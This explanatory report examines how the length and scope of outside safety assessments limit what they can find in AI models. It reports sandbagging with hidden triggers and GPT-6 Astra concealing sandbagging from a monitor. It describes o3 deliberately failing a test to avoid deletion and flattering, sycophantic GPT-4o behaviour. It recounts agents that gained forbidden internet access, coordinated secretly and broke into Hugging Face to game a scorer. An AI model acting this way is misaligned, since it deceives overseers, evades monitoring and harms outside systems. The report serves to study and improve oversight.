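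Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities in a small test set. They rely on a result from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, that the largest values in big samples tend to follow one of three patterns. They assume the Gumbel pattern. If p is the highest probability among n requests, −log(−log p) then rises linearly with log n, so each tenfold increase in requests shrinks −log p by the same factor.

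In an invented example, the highest probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 requests and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast shrinks it by another third each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

| Number of requests | Highest chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
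| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 15 |

An assessor who sent each of the first 1,000 requests once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, an AI model wrote 100,000 requests. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Across all settings, 72 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. When they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000, 86 percent were.

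The new method's average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. A simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the requests, not only the top ten, had an average error of about 250-fold. It also underestimated 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the new method. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

Forecasts were much better in multiple-choice tests of whether a model would seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. When no test prompt had made the model favour the bad option, the forecasts were off by an average factor of about 1.5. But a model's choice between two written options may not reliably predict what it would do as an agent.

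The method has several weaknesses. It uses only ten data points, so another test set could give a different forecast. Jones and colleagues simulated deployments at most a thousand times the size of the test set, but a billion uses is a million times as many as 1,000 tests. They also assumed that test requests and real requests come from the same source, and that attackers don't adapt to the model's answers. If a hidden trigger appears in one request in a million and makes the model misbehave every time, the top ten of 1,000 ordinary requests will probably contain no sign of it.

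For most of their forecasts, Jones and colleagues calculated the chance of a specific harmful answer from the model's token probabilities, which many outside assessors cannot see. Without them, an assessor has to estimate that chance by sending each request many times. In a smaller experiment that used this method, Jones and colleagues sent 10,000 requests for each substance tested, repeating each request at least 100 times. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

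### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make tests resemble real use by starting from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI does this. The company takes a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model and removes details that identify users. It cuts each conversation off after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new kinds. After release, OpenAI can run the same checks on real conversations and compare the rates of misbehaviour.

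OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across its forecasts of how often models misbehave. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before they looked at the real rates, although they had updated their method after the model's release. They made the forecasts for earlier models in hindsight. Where a real rate had changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of difficult prompts chosen because earlier models had failed on them.

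The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software, which they expect they can fix. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

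For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. It did better where rates changed by at least half, and was closer in 8 of those 11 cases. Developers most need to predict these cases, but they don't know in advance which ones they will be.

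OpenAI applied the method to GPT-6 Astra using 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. An LLM simulated the tools so that Astra could not damage live systems. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission or disabling monitoring, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the counts are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction is about 30 to 69 percent. However, Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for login credentials.

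OpenAI published this forecast when it released Astra. The system card changes it listed up to 29 September include no comparison of the forecast with Astra's behaviour after release. The evidence that such forecasts are accurate therefore comes from earlier models, mostly in ordinary chat. OpenAI also warns that its staff's coding tasks differ from what the public does with the model.

Neither model received a flag at the highest severity level, which covers actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. By the 3/n rule, this puts Astra's rate below about one in 18,000 tasks. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, but would happen about 100 times in a billion real conversations.

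### The sandbagging game

A model that conceals its behaviour is harder to assess than one that seldom misbehaves. One way a model can do this is by sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. If a model sandbags on tests of dangerous abilities, its developers could release it with safeguards that are too weak.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, by Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at UK AISI, tested whether assessors could detect sandbagging. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of similar size had to work out which ones were sandbagging without knowing how the red team had trained them. An earlier auditing game by Marks and colleagues inspired this one, but Taylor and colleagues added innocent models meant to look suspicious.

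The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models. The percentages in the table are the team's stated confidence that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What the red team had made | After 160 hours, without training | After 80 more hours, with training |
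|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking challenges only | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
| Maple | Innocent, but switches languages | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
| Baobab | Innocent, but overuses double negatives | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
| Yew | Innocent small model padded to look larger | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

In the first phase, the team judged only one model correctly and concluded that Cedar was the only one fit to deploy. Cedar was hard to catch because the red team had trained it to imitate a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. It showed its full ability only when the prompt began with a particular string of unusual tokens. Oak's trigger was even less conspicuous. Oak did well at hacking challenges when the description of its tools used two-space indentation, and badly when it used the usual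 four spaces.

One method, deception probes, pointed the team towards the right answer on Cedar. These simple detectors read a model's internal activity, and they indicated deception in many of the tests. But they also reacted to harmless habits such as Baobab's double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

Training gave much clearer evidence about Cedar, whose scores rose sharply after it was trained on one correct answer to a test question. This revealed that it had been sandbagging. Later analysis showed that training on one example from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. The same training sometimes raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging, so a rise is not proof of sandbagging.

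### Whether access or time mattered more

Training access made the biggest difference to detection in this game. After 160 hours without it, the team had missed Cedar and accused every innocent model. The team then got training access and, in 80 more hours, caught Cedar and cleared Maple. Another 80 hours of reading transcripts would probably have helped less, since the red team had designed the models to mislead people who read their transcripts.

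The team needed training access to catch Cedar, but it ran out of time to use that access fully on every model. It never trained Oak on the hacking challenges and never trained Yew at all. Taylor and colleagues think this training would probably have exposed Oak and cleared Yew, raising the score from two out of five to four. Baobab would still have been difficult, because training raised its scores on some tests even though it was innocent.

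This conclusion rests on one blue team and five models. The same people took part in both phases, so they already knew the models when they gained training access. Even their final score was slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses. The red team had trained the models directly to underperform, and a model that sandbagged strategically without such training might be easier or harder to expose.

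Studies with AI auditors cover more models, and they suggest that some kinds of access help much less than others. *AuditBench* (2026) reports how well an AI agent, given different tools, could identify hidden behaviours planted in 56 models that Anthropic has released. The agent did best with tools that worked through ordinary conversation, along with extra software that helped it use them well. Tools that read the models' internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent in one group of models but made little difference in another.

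Conversation may work well mainly on models whose output reveals their hidden behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model mentioned its planted bias in its reasoning and how often an auditor without internal access identified the bias. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that held hundreds of conversations in parallel found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. That is a good result for an automated search, but an assessor of a real model wouldn't know how many behaviours there were to find.

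GPT-6 Astra can conceal sandbagging when told to. OpenAI instructed it to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. This doesn't show that Astra tends to conceal sandbagging. When the prompt only mentioned that a monitor was present, Astra did not hide its sandbagging on this test.

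### Evaluation awareness

A model that can recognise a test can behave differently in it, even without a planted trigger. The cues can be as simple as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Williams and colleagues measured three signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2.

| | Real conversations | Simulated deployment | Alignment tests |
|---|---|---|---|
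| Separate copy of the model, when asked, calls it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | Practically 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% |
| Reasoning discusses grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62–76% |

The first row shows whether the model can tell a test from real use when asked, not whether it noticed during the task. The other two rows miss any awareness that the model leaves out of its written reasoning. UK AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 could identify tests far more often than it mentioned them, which suggests that unmentioned awareness is common.

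Newer models often voice more awareness that they are being tested, a problem Apollo encountered with Claude Opus 4.6. In Apollo's tests, GPT-5.5 voiced this awareness in 27.7 percent of samples, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 41 percent at the same reasoning setting.

Evaluation awareness matters only if it changes what the model does, and in some cases it has. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a chemistry test in which OpenAI's o3 model came across a note saying that models with high scores would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test, although nobody had told it to protect itself.

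People can disagree about what good behaviour in a test shows. In one of OpenAI's tests, models faced extremely hard hacking tasks with an easier, forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4 percent of runs and Astra in none. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that a model could pass many of the published tests without being aligned, and says that faking by Astra can't be ruled out. OpenAI says that Astra's result does not show that it would respect every limit in real use.

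### Why repeating a recognisable test adds little

Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test and otherwise misbehaves at its normal rate. If it recognises a fraction a of n tests, only the other n(1 − a) provide evidence about that rate. When all n tests are clean, the upper limit on the rate rises from 3/n to 3/[n(1 − a)]. The table shows this limit for 10,000 clean tests.

| Tests the model recognises | Tests that provide evidence | Upper limit on the real rate | Possible events in a billion uses |
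|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 0.06% | 600,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| All | 0 | None | Up to a billion |

If the model recognises 99 percent of tests as tests, assessors can in theory compensate by running 100 times as many. In practice, they don't know what percentage it recognises, and repeating a test tends to repeat the cue that allowed the model to recognise it.

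If a model recognises every run as a test, more clean runs don't help an assessor tell whether it is safe everywhere or only in tests. Suppose the assessor starts out thinking these two possibilities are equally likely. Both would produce clean results, so the assessor should still consider them equally likely after a million clean results.

Undetected misbehaviour has a similar effect. If a monitor catches only 11 percent of harmful events, 10,000 tests without an alarm put the rate of such events below about 0.27 percent, compared with 0.03 percent if the monitor caught them all. This is true even if the model never recognises that it is being tested.

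### Better evidence about concealed behaviour

Assessors can make tests harder to recognise, and Williams and colleagues' figures for GPT-5.2 suggest that replaying real conversations does this well. Coding tasks are harder to replay convincingly, because the model may call hundreds of tools and notice if one responds strangely. OpenAI improved its simulated tools by giving the LLM that simulates them the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge comparing a real run with a simulated one mistook the simulated one for real 11.6 percent of the time before these changes and 49.5 percent afterwards, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

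The simulation for GPT-6 Astra was less convincing. The judge mistook simulated runs for real ones 42.6 percent of the time, and Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of simulated runs, compared with 0.76 percent in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model had expressed such awareness, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra did better only because it recognised the simulation, but it doesn't rule out awareness that Astra never expressed.

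Outside assessors generally can't replay recent conversations because developers keep them private, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues instead tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. An assessor could prepare such a test before access begins, so it may suit short assessments. However, WildChat is a poor basis for testing agents because it contains only chat.

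Internal measurements could help when a model's words and actions reveal nothing. O'Brien argues that outside assessors need access to models' internals, information about training data, and more time, and believes that some techniques could neutralise a model's awareness of being tested. The sandbagging game gives this some support, since the probes did detect Cedar's deception. But it also shows that access to internals is not a quick solution, because the blue team would have needed time to learn which of the probes' alarms to ignore, preferably by testing the probes on models known to be innocent.

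Training records offer another kind of evidence, because a model may reveal something during training that it later conceals. OpenAI tracked how often Astra's reasoning discussed grading or monitoring during training, and found a slight increase that varied between datasets. It also measured how often such reasoning seemed to lead to good behaviour in tests, and noted that the reasoning might not stay visible. An outside assessor who receives only the finished model cannot check for this kind of change, but one whose assessment covered the training run could.

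## What a fixed scope leaves out

The developer and the outside assessor agree before testing starts whether the assessment will cover training. Extra days of testing don't widen that scope, so flaws outside it stay hidden.

Suppose the invented AI model with 100 flaws has 50 more, with the same mix of difficulty, in an area that the agreement excludes. After day 20, another 20 days on the original area would add about 12 findings. If the team spent those days on the excluded area instead, it would find about 17 flaws in the first 10 days and further flaws in the next 10, because it would be starting on easy flaws again. It would lose this advantage only if setup there took about half of the 20 days. A team that stays in the original area can find at most 100 of the 150 flaws.

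Assessments of AI models tend to exclude risks that nobody listed, the product built around the model, and versions that use more computing power. They also tend to exclude training and earlier checkpoints, long runs, groups of agents, the developer's internal use of the model, and the developer's own procedures.

### Risks nobody listed: the GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

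OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes, including one that used ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests on fixed sets of questions, asked experienced staff to talk to the model, ran safety tests, and tried the update on a small number of users. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them mainly to track progress. The release process included no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour explicitly discourage it and staff had discussed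 the risk for some time. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the process.

Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were more concerned about its changed tone and style, and sycophancy did not come up explicitly in the hands-on testing. OpenAI released the update despite these impressions, because the automated results generally looked good and the trial users seemed to like the model. It later called this "the wrong call". By Sunday, staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours.

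More time with the same tests would probably not have helped. A few testers noticed something odd before the release, so the behaviour can't have been very rare, and a test for it would probably have found it quickly. A longer trial could have strengthened the wrong conclusion. The trial measured users' ratings and preferences, and the update had been trained partly on such ratings. OpenAI acknowledges that users sometimes favour more agreeable answers, so more data would have given a more precise estimate of how much people liked a flattering model.

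OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promising to block releases over behaviour problems even when the evidence is only qualitative. The promise is more useful against other unlisted risks, because testers may sense that something is wrong before anyone has a test for it.

Automated monitors can have the same weakness. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a test of how well a misbehaviour monitor handles kinds of misbehaviour missing from its instructions. OpenAI took cases that the monitor rated 3 on a severity scale from 0 to 4, removed the description of that kind of misbehaviour from its instructions, and ran it again. The monitor still rated 95 percent of the cases at least 2, but fewer than half at 3. Human reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4, so they might never see more than half of the serious misbehaviour of an unlisted kind. OpenAI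 was developing further checks for unusual cases with lower ratings.

### The product and its high-compute versions

People use a model inside a product, with a system prompt, tools and sometimes a memory of earlier conversations. An assessor who tests the model without these may get different results. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse but had no evidence of a broad effect. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, changing two harness settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

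The product can also change after the assessment while the model stays the same. UK AISI therefore suggests testing again after significant changes, such as new tools or longer context windows, which let a model take in more text at once. It also suggests retesting when outside developments, such as better agent software, make an existing model more capable.

Some products run an existing model with more computing power. GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, runs GPT-5.5 with extra computation in parallel. OpenAI generally treated the safety results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for Pro's, and tested Pro separately only where it thought the extra computation could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed.

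This is a reasonable shortcut for checking which requests the model refuses, because both versions use the same underlying model. It is weaker for measuring dangerous abilities. Suppose the high-compute version makes eight independent attempts at a task and picks a successful one whenever there is one. If the ordinary version solves the task 5 percent of the time, the high-compute version would solve it 34 percent of the time. OpenAI's exceptions reduce this problem, but staff have to predict where the proxy will fail before they have the results that would show it. An assessor without access to the high-compute version can approximate it by running the ordinary version several times and having a model choose the best answer.

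### Training and use before release

METR argues that testing before release suits products such as cars and toys, where the main risk is to the customer. But an AI model can do harm before release if someone steals it, staff misuse it, or it pursues unintended goals during training or internal use. METR still considers pre-release tests necessary, but also wants developers to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use.

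Anthropic opened Claude Mythos Preview to internal testing on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing the model. An assessment that ended just before the announcement could have informed decisions about who should get access next, but could not have prevented harm during those six weeks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra that could block internal use as well as public release.

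Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues for examining training as well as the final checkpoint, mainly to detect scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers don't want. A scheming model can escape detection at the end of training if it chooses carefully when to misbehave and its reasoning is too hard to interpret. Apollo thinks such a model would probably be easier to detect partway through, before training had hidden the signs, but is very uncertain about this.

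A developer's own corrections could hide alarming reasoning from outside reviewers. Suppose staff notice such reasoning during training and train the model on examples with nicer reasoning. Each correction may be sensible, but after enough of them the model may have learned mainly to keep alarming thoughts out of its written reasoning. Someone who sees only the final model can't tell how many corrections there were or what prompted them. Apollo therefore wants developers to record these decisions and share the record with outside reviewers. Apollo plans to do such reviews itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument doesn't depend on who does them.

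### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face did not yet know where the agents came from. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible.

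OpenAI had been testing the models on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments without direct internet access, but could install software through a shared package service. They used that service to communicate with each other and to reach the internet.

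The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the technical report that OpenAI published with it, and the two companies' disclosures.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents in the package service |
| Late May | Agents gain unauthorised internet access, and an internal team notices some of this activity |
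| 27 June | Staff investigate an alert and trace it to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agent activity crashes the package service, and OpenAI takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
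| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | After another alert, OpenAI stops the ExploitGym runs and connects them with the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

OpenAI at first said the models had been trying to obtain the test's solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found a somewhat different motive. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed an automated scorer would also check whether they had found them legitimately. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version did not include that check, so they could have cheated successfully without the attack.

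### Why a test of the final checkpoint came too late

OpenAI first described the main model as "pre-release". A week later, it clarified that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. An assessment tied to a public release would therefore not have covered it.

The behaviour began well before any release OpenAI might have planned. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the model and found that attempts to probe computer systems and find hidden files had become more common, as had severe cases of unauthorised communication between agents. Some of this behaviour had earned rewards, which made it more likely to recur. The intrusion then happened while OpenAI was measuring the model's abilities. Even a perfect assessment of a later, final checkpoint would have come too late to prevent this harm, though it could have explained the danger.

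Testing the model in a public product might also have revealed very little. OpenAI later measured how often models tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the harness and system prompt of its public products could cut the rate more than 100-fold. Suppose a model does this in one of every 100 runs in the research set-up. A hundredfold drop would make that one in every 10,000, and an assessor who ran 1,000 tests on the product would have about a 90 percent chance of seeing no attempts.

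Apollo Research later wrote in a post on outside testing that final-checkpoint testing could not have caught the incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. This is true of the research prototype but a little too strong for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part and, Greenblatt (2026) estimates, accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity. Sol cheated frequently in METR's June assessment, which was a warning about one cause of the incident, though not about hundreds of agents working together.

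A third model was also outside any release assessment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 19 July this internal model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, used material left by earlier agents to gain administrator access inside OpenAI. OpenAI says that the model's post-training differed from Astra's, and that post-training shapes much of a model's behaviour. An assessment of the released Astra would therefore have provided limited evidence about this model.

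### Long runs and groups of agents

OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, but according to METR, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Assessors would not have seen this in a test that kept the agents apart, however many times they repeated it.

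Difficult tasks and long runs also made the problem more likely. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the message board when they had a larger reasoning budget. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved in OpenAI's own tests, some of which were impossible. These 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

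Assessors have good reason to remove impossible tasks, which distort measurements of ability. But in this case such tasks revealed how the agents behaved when they could not succeed honestly. To measure both ability and behaviour, assessors may need to keep some impossible tasks and score them separately.

Some problems may also appear only after many exchanges with a single model. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI therefore used simulated users to hold extended conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, and checked every reply for violations of its policies. Even if 99 percent of replies are safe, a conversation with 50 replies has about a 40 percent chance of containing at least one unsafe reply, assuming failures are independent.

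### The developer's own procedures

Tests of a model don't show whether the developer's staff will act on an alarm. OpenAI had two warnings before it resumed cybersecurity testing in July. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. A month later, staff traced the 27 June alert to ExploitGym agents that were misusing the package service, but the run continued.

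The leaders handling the outage of 4–5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They had the package service repaired and security flaws fixed, and testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says in its public summary that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report, published the same day, says only that they "could have".

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That claim may be optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. An earlier alert might also have changed little, since staff had left the run going after the June alert. Under a new rule for the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity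 if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The outside investigation shows the difference between adding time and widening scope. Two METR staff members and Greenblatt, from the nonprofit Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI. OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total. On the second visit they ran more experiments and asked how OpenAI had compiled the data. On the third they received a more complete set of transcripts. METR believes the broader data greatly strengthened the report.

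OpenAI limited the investigation to events from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards that agents had used during training since May and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. Greenblatt adds that the agreement ruled out questions about the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. These exclusions stayed in place even though the investigators spent three times as long as planned.

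They also ran short of time to read the transcripts. There were about 1,300, each extremely long, so they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable". With more time, they could have read more of the July transcripts without AI help, but none from the training runs in May.

### Sorting missed problems by cause

If someone noticed a problem and could have acted before it did harm, the response was at least partly at fault. A problem that nobody noticed was outside the agreed scope if that scope allowed no test that could have revealed it. If the scope did allow such a test, the assessors may have run out of time, chosen poor tests or been unlucky.

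The table applies this to several cases, including two questions that assessors could not answer. Some cases have more than one cause.

| Problem or unanswered question | Outside the scope | Not reached in time | Found but not acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | No test for it in the release process | | Testers' unease |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Training and internal research models | | Sighting in May and alert in June |
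| Alignment of Claude Opus 4.6 | | Apollo had no time to develop new experiments | |
| GPT-6 Astra's evasion of monitors as an agent | | UK AISI did not finish its agentic tests | |
| FINN.no's exposed access key | Package excluded from the bounty | | |
| Talking doll that strangers could control | | | Manufacturer sold it despite the report |

The testers' unease about GPT-4o was a weaker finding than the report on the doll, because the testers had not identified the problem, while Wright's team had explained both the flaw and the fix. The unease still belongs in the last column because OpenAI knew about it and chose to release the update.

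The classification can change as more information comes out. OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July did not mention the warnings in May and June, so a reader at the time could reasonably have blamed the Hugging Face incident on an unforeseen weakness in an internal test. The later account showed that OpenAI had also failed to act on what some of its staff knew.

### METR's assessment of four companies

Assessors can avoid many of these exclusions by examining the company instead of one model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had an assessment window from 16 February to 16 March, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR therefore had 21 weekdays to cover four companies, about as many as the EU's code of practice expects for one model.

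Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR combined this with its own tests, published research and the findings of an exercise in which outsiders worked inside Anthropic. Because the assessment was not tied to a public release, it could cover models the companies might never sell.

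METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust. The Hugging Face incident four months later fits this judgement fairly well. The agents acted for days without permission, but OpenAI shut them down once it understood what they were doing.

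METR assessed only the risk from misaligned agents inside the companies, so a jailbreak of a public chatbot, for example, was out of scope. The assessment also covered a fixed period, which ended almost two months before the first note between agents at OpenAI, dated 12 May. METR planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, which could cover developments like this one.

The terms also limited what readers could learn. Companies could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned only the redactions it judged highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Any company could withdraw without public notice before approving the use of its non-public information, so readers might not have known if a fifth company had taken part and left. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried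 not to invite comparisons between the companies. However, the companies did not have the right to approve the report as a whole, which they had under some earlier agreements.

METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment risks than assessments of one model at its public release. METR says the breadth of the analysis and the depth of access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats it had needed in earlier projects.

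### The case for narrow scopes

A narrow scope lets assessors examine one question in more depth, as UK AISI did when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 for sabotage in three working days. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, argues that outside assessors are particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, where the developer may lack data or expertise. A biosecurity specialist may learn more from a week of biology tests than from a week split between biology, staff procedures and training records.

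Narrow tests are also easier to compare. When UK AISI gives similar tasks to successive models, a change in the results is reasonable evidence that the models differ. If each assessment covers different risks with different access, readers can't easily tell whether a worse result is due to a more dangerous model or a more thorough assessor. Company-wide assessments have this problem too, because companies may organise their work differently and disclose different information.

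Security is another reason to leave things out of scope. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out that developers need to protect their systems, while assessors need to keep some tests private so that the results remain valid. Apollo Research separates information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from secrets that fit in a few sentences, such as details of an algorithm. An assessor can study bulk data on the developer's own computers, with limits on how much leaves them. Those limits don't protect a short secret, which an assessor can remember, so developers have to rely mainly on confidentiality agreements or keep the secret out of scope.

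A narrow scope can also make responsibility clearer. If an assessor answers one stated question, the developer can't reasonably present the result as approval of everything else. The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessments complement a company's internal safety processes but do not replace them. This division of responsibility works only if the company covers what the outsiders leave out. OpenAI did not test the GPT-4o update for sycophancy or stop the ExploitGym runs in June, though it alone was responsible for both.

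## Ways to change the length and scope of assessments

Developers, regulators and assessors have proposed several ways to give assessments more time or a wider scope. Each would help assessors find some of the problems they now miss, but not others. For example, wider access achieves little if assessors have no time to use it.

### Minimum periods

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary set of rules that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code requires developers to give testing teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. Its example is "a period of at least 20 business days", which it describes as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". Systemic risks are large-scale dangers from the most capable models, such as cyber attacks and loss of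 human control.

The 20 days are therefore a guideline rather than a strict minimum. The right period depends on the risk, the testing method and how new the method is. The guideline applies to outside assessors as well as the developer's own teams, but in two cases a developer does not need outside assessors.

One case is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has been through the full process or was on the market before the code. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm. The model must also score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk, and the developer must have no other reason to expect more danger. The other is when the developer searches early for a qualified assessor, perhaps through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds none. It must then allow for the extra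 uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside assessments, gives a similar figure of at least 20 business days, which it describes as "often necessary" for "substantially novel systems", according to miclchen. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) cites early adoption of the standard by METR, SecureBio and the research organisation Transluce.

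Neither document has made 20-day windows common. Among the windows with published lengths, only METR's with GPT-5 may have been that long.

### Waiting periods before internal use

The EU code requires a full assessment before release, but by then the developer's staff may have been using the model for weeks. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, November 2026) proposes a fixed wait before any internal use other than safety testing. The developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the checkpoint's exact parameters, with an auditor, and the wait would begin that day. It would last 10 calendar days at first and might later rise to 90, because problems with groups of agents, long tasks and memory take longer to appear.

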